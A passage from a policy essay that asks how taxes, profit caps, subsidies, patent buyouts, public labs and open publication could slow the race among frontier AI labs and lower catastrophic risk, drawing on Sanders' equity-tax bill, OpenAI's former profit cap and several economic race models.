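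The shares would go into a public fund, which Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion. Each year the fund would spend 5% of its value on direct payments and services such as health care and education. If all of that money went to direct payments, everyone in the country would get a little over $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The President would nominate the members from names supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would be for an expert in AI safety.

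The bill would also break up companies that run both AI and other businesses. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the AI company couldn't own or lend to the other business, or share directors with it. Companies that moved abroad would still owe the tax if they were managed in the United States or kept mostly the same shareholders. A company that refused to pay would owe the shares plus a $1 million penalty, which is negligible for a company that owes $750 billion of stock.

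It isn't clear where the yearly 5% would come from. Labs that lose money don't usually pay dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holdings each year, the public's 50% stake would shrink to 30% in ten years.

As a tax, the levy would not weaken the race among existing labs. It takes half of the winner and half of every loser, so it is the flat tax in the first row of the table. Breaking up the large companies could even strengthen the race. Google would lose its search business in a catastrophe, so it has a lot to protect whether or not it wins in AI. A separate Google AI company would have the same prize to win but much less to protect, which is like lowering *B*. But it would also lose the advertising profits that now help pay for its research, which might slow it down.

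The shares come with votes, however, which could matter a great deal. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". According to a Bloomberg report cited by 杨 (2026) in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*, the government would get equal representation on each company's board and could block harmful decisions.

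A fund that owned half of every lab would also have different interests from an ordinary shareholder. It would gain nothing when one lab took the prize from another, but it would benefit through its shares in all of them when one lab's caution made a catastrophe less likely. In Gan's model, such an owner would want any lab to accept a month's delay that removed at least 0.25% of hazard, the same hurdle as under a common rule. If managers gave equal weight to the fund's interest in all three labs and to the private shareholders' interest in their own, the hurdle would be 2.25%, compared with 8.3% now, and the chance of catastrophe would fall below a third. This calculation again uses Gan's formula, and it assumes that the commission votes with the whole industry in mind.

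The same arrangement could hurt customers, because an owner of every competitor doesn't want them to undercut one another. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that shared shareholders raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, though other economists dispute this. The bill directs commissioners to promote fair competition, but also to promote public safety and keep the fund solvent, and these goals will sometimes conflict.

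The more serious worry is that the government would start to want AI companies to win. The fund would own no part of Chinese labs, so it would lose money if they overtook American ones. Voters would also notice if their payments fell. If a safety rule lowered AI companies' value by a fifth, each person would receive about $200 less a year. People can become attached to such payments. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 1999 its voters rejected, by 83% to 17%, a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, argues that a government can't regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them.

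A public stake would probably weaken the race between American labs and strengthen the one between countries. Whether the total danger fell would depend on which race was causing more of it. The commission would also need enough independence to resist a President and Congress who both wanted bigger payments before the next election.

Critics have mostly attacked the bill on economic grounds. The Center Square quotes one policy analyst who calls it "nutty" and others who warn that companies would move abroad or fall behind foreign competitors. Investors would also have good reason to hold back. In the earlier example, handing over half the shares would cut their average payoff from $15 billion to $7.5 billion, less than the $10 billion they put in. A tax on shares is harsher than a tax on profit at the same rate because it also takes half of the money investors contributed. Calling the tax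 "one-time" wouldn't reassure the backers of new companies, who would expect to face the same tax later.

Collecting a tax in shares instead of money has some legal precedent. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* points out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

Public ownership also has supporters outside the left. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, although neither proposed giving up half of its shares. President Trump ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and his administration has since taken stakes in steel, chip and rare earth companies. The Chinese outlet that published 杨's report had reported on June 6 that Trump supported government stakes in top AI companies. Sanders had not discussed the bill with the administration when he announced it.

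Ramzanali cites a survey in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, and another in which 69% of working-class voters wanted to tax large companies that replace workers with AI. Advocacy groups published both surveys, and people who support an AI tax may not want the government to take half of a company.

The bill is now S. 4825 in the Senate. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

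### Companies that promise to share

Labs could also limit their own rewards. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed a contract for this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A company that signed would promise to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever became enormous. The proposal's illustrative scale works like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts below assume a world output of about $120 trillion a year.

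| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of the profit in this band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Under $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

These thresholds are so high that the clause would hardly affect the present race. If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation were 25 times its future yearly profit, the company would earn $60 billion a year and owe nothing. A company with ten times that profit would owe $4.8 billion, or 0.8% of its profit. Even a company whose profit equaled a tenth of the world's output would give away only about 18%.

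"The Windfall Clause" (O'Keefe et al.) was mainly meant to share the gains from AI if one company became richer than any in history, so a very high profit threshold makes sense. The threshold also makes the pledge easy to sign, because a company gives up nothing unless it succeeds beyond almost any investor's expectations. But a pledge that costs a lab so little can't do much to slow it down. No frontier lab is known to have signed one.

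OpenAI placed a stricter limit on itself. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Later investors were supposed to have lower caps. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said at the time that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

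A cap like this is a 100% tax on returns above a threshold, which in principle is a good way to shrink a prize. But there is little sign that it slowed OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022 and set off much of the present race while the cap was in force. Perhaps a return of 100 times the investment was still more than enough reason to race. OpenAI's leaders may also have wanted influence and credit, which the cap didn't limit.

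OpenAI dropped its profit cap before it had limited anyone's returns. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. Investors in later funding rounds reportedly made some of their money conditional on a new corporate structure. In May 2025 Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many good AI companies. OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares that October.

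Altman's explanation shows why it is hard for one lab to cap its investors' returns alone. It has to compete for money and staff with labs that have no cap. OpenAI's cap became a burden just when competition made it most useful. If every lab had been under the same cap, OpenAI would have had much less reason to drop it.

The promise still had some value, because the non-profit had a legal claim on the profits above the cap, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object if it gave up that claim for too little. After negotiating with them, OpenAI left the non-profit with about 26% of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The limit on private gains was removed, but the non-profit kept some of the money because the attorneys general had the power to defend its claim.

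### Paying labs to be careful

Governments could make caution cheaper for labs without reducing the reward for winning. Faivre and Cen mention tax credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, and a government could offer similar credits for safety research. Labs without profits have no income tax to reduce, so the government would have to pay them the credit in cash. It would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a lab with billions of dollars of credits at stake would label as much of its work as it could as safety research.

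A credit would also have the same weakness as a safety requirement, because labs would race harder as the danger fell. If it raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 10%, the racing labs in Gan's model would raise their research share from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. If safety research instead became 25% more productive, the chance would fall to 63% at the labs' old speed, but only to 66% after they sped up. These improvements are worthwhile, but they would leave most of the danger in place.

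Another option is to sell computing power cheaply to careful labs. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model labs that split their spending between performance, which helps a lab beat its rivals, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The researchers calculate what each lab would do at different prices for computing power.

When the labs are alike, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if extra resources raise performance faster than safety. Otherwise, a tax makes a disaster more likely, because it reduces the labs' safety more than their performance. Nobody knows which is true of real AI research, which is another reason to be wary of a general tax on computing power.

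Subsidising one lab can greatly reduce the risk of disaster, or it can increase it. Jensen and his co-authors found that a large enough subsidy to a single lab could make the chance of disaster as small as one liked. A lab that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race. Subsidising a lab that was much more concerned about safety than its rivals also usually made the outcome safer, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more concerned often made it more dangerous. This is probably because a modest subsidy can bring two labs closer together, and labs take less care when the race is close.

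A government would therefore have to pick the right lab and then help it enormously. Every lab would claim to be the careful one. The policy would also use public money to create the dominant AI company that many people fear.

Punishing careless labs has its own problems. The Anh Han and colleagues, in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), study a race in which developers choose between working safely and working fast. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *q* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. In a short race for a large prize, two safe developers do better on average than two unsafe ones if

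*q* > 1 − 1/*s*

But a developer that doesn't know what its rival will do is tempted to be unsafe, because a fast developer beats a safe one. If it thinks either choice by the rival is equally likely, it will work safely only if

*q* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Suppose unsafe work is 50% faster. If the chance of disaster is above 78%, developers choose safety without any penalty. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but they race anyway, so a penalty helps. Below 33%, the faster work is worth the risk to them as a group, and Han and his co-authors call it over-regulation when a penalty stops that work. They found that rewarding safe developers avoids this problem, because a reward can speed up safe work without slowing anyone else down.

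The 33% limit is much too high for AI because the calculation counts only what developers gain and lose. If a disaster also harmed everyone else, penalties would make sense at a far lower risk. But whatever the danger, a government that fines every fast developer will stop some useful work, and it will stop more if it has overestimated the risk.

In a later paper, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han and colleagues suggest penalising developers that promise to work safely and then break the promise, but not those that never make it. In their model of a short race, this led to good outcomes at every level of risk.

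The penalty would have to be huge for real labs. In Gan's main case, a one-month lead is worth about 2.5% of everything a lab has at stake. For OpenAI, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is about $31 billion, so a smaller fine would be cheaper than keeping the promise. Labs would also need a reason to sign, such as public contracts or cheaper computing power available only to signatories.

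## Can public money replace the market's reward?

Under taxes and fines, the market still determines which research is worth doing. A government could instead fund research directly in exchange for the results, as governments have long done in medicine and defence.

A government can't make winning the AI race less attractive just by offering the winner public money. If the winning lab can choose between the offer and the market's reward, it will take whichever is worth more, and if it can keep both, winning is worth even more. To shrink the prize, the government would also have to take away some of the market's reward, or else pay the losers.

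### Five ways to pay for an idea

| Method | Who chooses the goal | Who pays for failure | Is the result free to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Researchers propose, an agency picks | The public | Usually, though universities can patent it |
| Cash prize | The sponsor | The entrants | Only if the rules require it |
| Patent buyout | The inventor | The inventor and investors | Usually |
| Advance purchase commitment | The sponsor | Mostly the companies | No, but the sponsor can cap the price |
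| Public laboratory | The government | The public | If the government publishes it |

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. This suits research with no obvious product, but the funding agency can't easily tell how hard the researchers are working or whether they are pursuing its goal. Kremer (1998) adds in *Patent Buyouts* that well-organised groups can lobby for more than their share of the money.

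A cash prize pays only for success. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and in Napoleon's time the French government offered 12,000 francs for a way to preserve food. The sponsor has to know what it wants and be able to recognise it, but it doesn't need to know who will succeed or how. The entrants also need money of their own. When a New York hotel owner offered $25,000 in 1919 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris, nobody competed for it in the first five years. Trying to build a frontier AI model costs far more than attempting a flight, so a cash prize would mostly attract labs that already had investors.

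Cash prizes can replace the market's reward if the law removes that reward. In 2011 Senator Sanders proposed a bill to open all prescription drugs to generic competition and pay their developers from a public fund. The fund would have received 0.55% of national output, then about $80 billion a year. The bill never got a vote. A similar law for AI would be harder to write, because labs rely on secrecy more than on patents. Besides ending patent enforcement, the government would have to make labs hand over their methods and trained models.

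### Buying a patent and giving it away

In 1839 the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, the first practical form of photography. Louis Daguerre had failed to find a private buyer at 200,000 francs. The government gave him a pension of 6,000 francs a year and his partner 4,000, and let everyone outside England use the process for free. Photographers around the world quickly adopted it, and other inventors improved the chemistry and the lenses.

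The difficulty is knowing what to pay. Kremer proposed an auction:

1. An inventor who wants to sell puts the patent up for auction, and companies submit sealed bids.
2. The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a company, and offers the inventor a multiple of that.
3. The inventor can accept the offer or keep the patent.
4. If the inventor accepts, the government usually makes the invention free for all. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent and pays the second-highest bid.

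The random sales give companies a reason to bid honestly, because they may have to pay. Kremer estimated from studies of private and social returns to research that an original invention may be worth 3.33 times as much to society as to its inventor. He used a more cautious figure of two for most of the analysis.

Suppose a drug patent is worth between $100 million and $500 million, with every value equally likely, and only the inventor knows which. Kremer's formula gives these results:

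| The government's multiple | Companies bid | Offer to the inventor | Inventors who sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | None |
| 1.5 | $200 million | $300 million | Half |
| 2 | $300 million | $600 million | All |

If the government pays inventors only what companies bid for their patents, companies expect only the worst patents to be sold, so they bid the minimum and nobody sells. If the government pays twice the bid, even the owner of a $500 million patent sells, so companies can safely bid the average value, $300 million. The government then pays $600 million for each patent. If it resells one in ten for $300 million, its average net cost is $570 million per patent.

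The scheme's weak point is that inventors and bidders could collude. If an inventor persuaded every company to add $100 million to its bid, the inventor would get $200 million more each time, while the winning company would overpay only one time in ten. Kremer suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, so that an inventor would have to bribe at least three companies. A later paper, *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts*, models a buyout that uses market results to set the payment, and it accounts for the possibility that inventors inflate their sales.

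Inventors also have to trust the government to pay. In 1802, South Carolina agreed to buy Eli Whitney's rights to the cotton gin for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had him arrested, though the legislature reversed this in 1804.

Kremer thinks medicines are the best candidates for patent buyouts, partly because bidders can use clinical trial results to judge what they are worth. AI methods go through no such trials, have weak patent protection, and tend to be valuable only in combination. Suppose two training methods are worth $10 million each alone and $100 million together to a private owner, and twice as much to society. If one is already free, or soon will be, the other adds $90 million, and the government pays double that, or $180 million. Buying both this way costs $360 million, though the pair is worth only $200 million to society. Kremer would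 make owners sell such patents together, which is practical for two patents but probably not for the hundreds of small tricks behind a frontier model.

Kremer's buyout also makes winning more attractive, because it pays a markup to encourage research that the market underproduces. In Gan's race model, doubling the prize would raise *p* from 0.50 to 0.67 and the hurdle for a month's delay from 8.3% to 10.8%, if losing labs were worth the same as before. Free use of the winner's method might help the losers and offset part of this increase. A society worried about haste would need a much smaller markup or none, but then few labs would sell.

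### Promising to buy something that doesn't exist yet

A sponsor can also promise to buy a product once somebody makes it. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, which was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the results in *Advance Market Commitments*, though they helped design the scheme and so aren't neutral judges of it.

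Each company got a share of the fund in proportion to the doses it promised to supply. Two companies each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the 200 million the sponsors thought poor countries would need, so each was entitled to $225 million. In return, they accepted a maximum price of $3.50 a dose for ten years. Tying the money to capacity was important because, if the sponsors had only added a subsidy to each dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, just more slowly.

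By 2020 companies had developed three vaccines under the scheme, and health services had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the scheme. The best comparison is with a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. Pneumococcal vaccination in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccination did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

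This is encouraging, but the vaccines were already in late clinical trials, so the scheme mainly got factories built. It is weaker evidence on whether a promise to buy can produce a new invention. A purchase commitment also needs a precise description of the product, and "a safe AI" is much harder to describe than a vaccine against certain strains of a bacterium. Such commitments might work better for narrower products that labs have little reason to build, such as a tool that detects one well-defined kind of dangerous behaviour in other companies' models.

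### Taxing the winner and paying for second place

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, combine several of these ideas. They treat the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays for its research and at most one wins. A lab's chance of winning is

*a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

where *x* is the lab's own research effort and *y* is its rivals'. The best chance the lab's technology could ever give it is *a*, and *b* measures how hard the problem is. If a unit of effort costs *c* and the prize is worth 1, the lab breaks even when everyone's effort adds up to

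*a*/*c* − *b*

Naudé and Dimitri assume that labs care about winning and will spend until they just break even. The lab with the highest break-even point therefore keeps spending until nobody else can enter without losing money.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth $100 billion, *b* is 0.1, *c* is 1, and *a* is 0.5 for a strong lab and 0.4 for a weaker one. The strong lab spends $40 billion and has a 40% chance of building AGI. The weaker lab would get back at most 80 cents on average for each dollar it spent, so it stays out.

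In this model, the weaker lab enters the race if the strong one cares about profit rather than winning at any cost. The strong lab then spends only $8 billion and the weaker one $22 billion. Their combined chance of building AGI falls to 32%, and the weaker lab is now more likely to win. The profit motive therefore slows the race, even though it adds a competitor.

The first proposal would tax the winner according to how safe its AI is. The government would give the AI a safety score *f* from 0 to 1 and set the tax rate at 1 − *f*. The second would pay for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI, so a lab that misses the main goal can still earn something. The table continues the example and assumes that a lab with unlimited money would have a 50% chance of reaching only the lesser goal.

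| Policy | Lab that enters | Spending | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strong | $40 billion | 40% |
| 50% tax on any winner | Strong | $15 billion | 30% |
| 50% tax on the strong lab, none on the weaker but safer lab | Weaker | $30 billion | 30% |
| $40 billion for the lesser goal | Strong | $60 billion | 43% |

The safety tax has an advantage over a flat tax because it can change which lab enters. In the example, the safer lab replaces the strong lab once the strong lab's tax rate is above 20%. At a rate of 80%, the strong lab wouldn't enter even without competition. But the government would have to measure safety correctly and before release, because a tax charged after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

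The second prize has the opposite effect on research. Naudé and Dimitri warn that it would make AGI more likely, and so make public control more urgent. They favour it anyway, because they expect better-funded research to be of better quality. The model doesn't support this, since it has no separate measure of safety. In *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*, a World Economic Forum article for general readers, Naudé argues that a second prize would also make labs cooperate more and compete less intensely, but the model doesn't show that either.

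Gan's model gives better support for paying the losers. Suppose the winner of a three-lab race would be worth $4 trillion and each loser $1 trillion. If a government gave each loser another $1 trillion, the hurdle for a month's delay would fall from 8.3% to 4.5%, the same as with a two-thirds tax on the prize. Both models could be right about different stages of the race. A reward for second place makes the race a better investment before investors commit their money, but makes losing less painful once the labs are racing. The payments would total $2 trillion, though, so the tax looks much more practical.

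Naudé and Dimitri would pay the second prize through a government procurement contract for the AI, with safety requirements written into it. They say that buying AGI this way would amount to nationalising it. Governments have shaped young industries as customers before. In 1965 two American programmes, the Apollo moon landings and the Minuteman missile, used more than 95% of all computer chips, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024). AI companies have many other customers, so a government that wanted similar influence over Anthropic would have to compete with buyers who spend $17 billion a quarter.

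### What public research money has achieved

The best evidence on grants comes from American medicine. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) studied cases where quirks in the rules of the National Institutes of Health gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents.

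Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat also traced 365,380 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent, but 30.8% produced research that a private-sector patent later cited, according to the American innovation group SSTI. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that grants for basic research were about as likely to contribute to patents as grants for applied research. A citation doesn't prove that a company needed the research, but the figures suggest that scientists can produce useful ideas without having a product in mind or expecting to get rich from one.

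But public money doesn't seem to replace private research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, and French companies over 35. Governments might support industries that are already growing, so the economists looked at changes in defence budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics. For example, a country that raises its defence research gives much more to aerospace than to textiles, whatever is happening in either industry.

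When government-funded research rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by 5% to 6%. In American aerospace, about $3 billion of public defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion of extra private research. Companies in the same industry in other countries also spent more.

If AI follows the same pattern, a large public programme would encourage private labs, including foreign ones, to spend more. That would help a government that wants more research but create a problem for one that wants to calm a race. Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons for the pattern, including that knowledge spreads between companies and that public contracts pay for shared laboratories. A public programme that published safety research and trained no frontier models might have less of this effect.

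Some of the extra spending may only have raised salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that American public research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, because the number of scientists can't grow quickly. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that get no public money, so they do less of it.

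Top AI researchers are scarce too, so a public lab would probably have to hire many of them away from private labs. That would be a drawback if the aim were more research, but it is an advantage if the aim is to slow the leading labs, at least until universities train more researchers.

### Public budgets and frontier budgets

Public AI projects are much smaller than frontier labs. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $17.6 billion, or $190 million a day. The table compares public projects with that figure, using rough exchange rates.

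| Project | Budget | Status | Equivalent in Anthropic's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | 20 million francs, plus 10 million hours of chip time for the wider programme | Released in September 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Open models for science, United States | $152 million, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia | Announced in August 2025 | 19 hours |
| Genesis Mission, United States | Over $320 million in first investments | Began in November 2025 | Under 2 days |
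| National AI Research Resource, United States | $2.6 billion over six years, as proposed in 2023 | Pilot since 2024, with far less money | 2 weeks |
| Gigafactories, European Union | About €30 billion for seven | Planned | 6 months |
| "CERN for AI", Europe | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | Proposal by a think tank | 6 to 7 months |

The comparison is crude because much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers and a data centre lasts for years. But only the last two rows are close to the scale of a frontier lab, and neither describes a working one.

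Apertus is the closest thing to a finished public alternative. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and released the model with its training data and methods. It did well against other fully open models but wasn't close to the best commercial ones. A model like this is useful to researchers and to a country that doesn't want to depend on foreign companies. It isn't good enough to compete with the frontier labs' best models, so it probably has no effect on how fast those labs develop new ones.

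The European gigafactories are large computing centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that seven of them would cost about €30 billion, most of which is meant to come from private investors. She has compared the project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. But CERN runs experiments and publishes the results, while a gigafactory would provide computing power that companies could also use to race for AI breakthroughs.

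The American programmes mostly help scientists use AI. The National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computing power and data, much of which companies donated during the pilot. The Genesis Mission connects the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers to AI systems for scientific research. The $152 million for open models goes to a team led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

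The proposal closest to a public frontier lab is a plan for a "CERN for AI", published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Most of the plan's budget would go on computing power. The name is misleading about cost, because the plan would need much more money than the real CERN, which costs a little over a billion Swiss francs a year.

Governments could afford a frontier lab if they made it a high enough priority. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $27 billion in today's money, and that putting a person on the moon cost $318 billion. The United States spent about $78 billion on defence research in 2016 alone, slightly more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its present rate. But Anthropic's future commitments total $895 billion, nearly three times the cost of the moon landing, and it is one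 of several competing labs.

### When a public lab would calm the race

A well-funded public lab could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether it joins the race. In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab that competes like the other three makes a catastrophe more likely. If a government instead bought one of the three labs and withdrew it from the race, the other two would be in roughly a two-lab race, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53%. This assumes that the public lab itself would add little danger.

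A government that wants to slow the race should take over existing capacity if it can, and avoid building more. Buying a frontier lab at late 2026 valuations would cost more than a trillion dollars. Hiring away its researchers would be cheaper, though the lab could raise their pay to keep them. A public stake in every lab, like the one Sanders proposes, would give the government part ownership of existing capacity without creating another competitor.

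A public lab could also be careful if it were far ahead of everyone else, as in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model of subsidies. But a government starting now would first have to pass through the dangerous stage of being a close competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that public entry can help under some conditions, but only if the entrant is cautious.

Governments are not obviously more cautious than companies. They compete for prestige and military advantage, and they may dislike losing even more than companies do. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, labs take more risks the more they dislike a rival's success. An investor in a losing company can buy shares in the winner, but a government that loses an arms race cannot offset its loss that way. The order that created the Genesis Mission compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, and in 2016 defence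 accounted for 57% of American public research spending. This objection to public funding seems right for a lab that answers to one powerful country.

Rivalry between countries is a weaker motive for a lab that many of them own, because the members can't use the lab to beat one another. CERN's founding treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results. A similar treaty for AI would be harder to keep, since governments and companies could use the results almost at once. It also wouldn't reassure countries that hadn't joined. If the United States and China both stayed out, a strong European "CERN for AI" would be one more competitor for each of them.

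## Would open sharing remove the advantage of being first?

If AI labs had to publish their discoveries, as CERN does, competitors could use the winner's methods and being first would be worth less. But academic scientists already work under a similar rule and still compete hard to be first, so publication doesn't remove every reason to hurry.

### How scientists get paid in credit

The sociologist Robert Merton described a "communist norm" in science, under which a discovery belongs to everyone and the discoverer shouldn't keep it secret or charge for it. In return, other scientists recognise who made it. Merton wrote in 1957 that this recognition is the only property right a scientist has left. Credit leads to jobs, grants and prizes, and most of it goes to whoever publishes first. The wish for credit therefore makes scientists share their findings and race to be first. Robert Gallo and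 Luc Montagnier fought so bitterly over who had discovered HIV that two governments had to step in.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists lose by coming second. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually releases it two to six months later, when the paper appears. Hill and Stein used the upload dates to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before seeing each other's work. They also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect in such a race.

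| | What scientists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after a team submits its paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The losing paper still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46%. Losing reduced citations to newcomers' later work by 34%, compared with 16% for established scientists.

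The rewards in commercial AI are probably split much less evenly than citations are. In Gan's main case, the winner is worth four times as much as each loser. If each loser were instead worth 79% as much as the winner, matching the real split of citations, Gan's formula would put the hurdle for a month's delay at about 2% instead of 8.3%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to somewhere between 12% and 33%. But labs would act on the loss they expected, and if they expected to lose 59%, as the scientists did, the hurdle would be 5.6%.

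Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) examines how racing affects the quality of scientific work. They measured each protein structure's potential by predicting its citations from what was known about the protein beforehand. Structures with high potential (the 90th percentile) were 60% more likely to attract a race than those with low potential (the 10th). Teams finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on objective technical measures of quality.

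To check whether important proteins were just harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, the quality of the structures fell less as the proteins' potential rose. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several fields planned to work faster and do fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

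Later teams made up for most of the lost quality in protein structures, but usually by running entirely new experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. If a rushed AI project causes a catastrophe, there may be no chance to redo the work as scientists can with a poor protein structure.

### If every lab published everything at once

Structural biologists can race because they keep their work secret until they finish it. Gan considers a stricter kind of openness, in which every AI lab immediately publishes each finding about how to make models more capable. All the labs then build on the same findings and reach each level of capability together.

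Suppose one of three labs cuts its research by enough to delay this shared progress by a month.

1. The delay affects its rivals equally, so its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three.
2. The danger falls at all three labs, by the full value of a month, *V*. A lab working in secret could reduce only its own third of the danger.
3. The lab's only cost is *r*, the cost of waiting a month for its money.

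The lab therefore accepts the delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*, the same condition as under a common rule. It has to cut its research deeply to cause a whole month's delay, because it supplies only a third of what the labs publish. But a smaller cut shrinks the benefit and the cost in the same proportion, so the decision is the same.

With Gan's numbers, the hurdle falls to 0.25% a month and the chance of catastrophe to 6%, even though no government tells the labs how fast to go. A tax that took the entire prize would lower the chance only to 12%, because each lab would still bear just a third of the danger from its own research.

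Gan names three ways real publication would fall short of this, the simplest of which is delay. If rivals learn of each finding six months late, a lab can get up to six months ahead, which by Gan's formula raises its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 44%. The leading labs are probably only a few months apart already, so a rule that let them wait six months to publish would change very little.

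Labs might also keep some research private, and any unpublished advantage would give a lab a reason to hurry again. This would be hard to prevent even if labs obeyed the sharing rule, because much of a lab's know-how is unwritten.

The last problem is that foreign labs could read the findings without publishing their own, and would then know everything the open labs knew and more. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, but points out that sharing only among domestic labs would require some limit on foreign access. For that limit to work, thousands of people at competing companies would have to keep the same secrets, and labs already struggle to keep their own.

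### When openness brings in more competitors

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects openness to make the race tighter and probably faster. If everyone has the same algorithms, more groups can build AI nearly as good as the leader's, so the leader can't slow down without being overtaken.

Suppose making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A leader with a year's advantage can do this work and still be first, but a leader with a month's advantage would have to let a less careful team overtake it. The same is true if safety precautions make an AI run a hundred times slower. The more groups there are near the frontier, the more likely at least one will go ahead without the precautions.

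Gan and Bostrom disagree because they make different assumptions about what sharing does.

| | Gan | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors | Fixed | Grows, because newcomers can use the published methods |
| What one lab may still have that others lack | Nothing | Computing power, data or a final idea |
| What happens if one lab slows down | Everyone slows down a little | Others overtake it |
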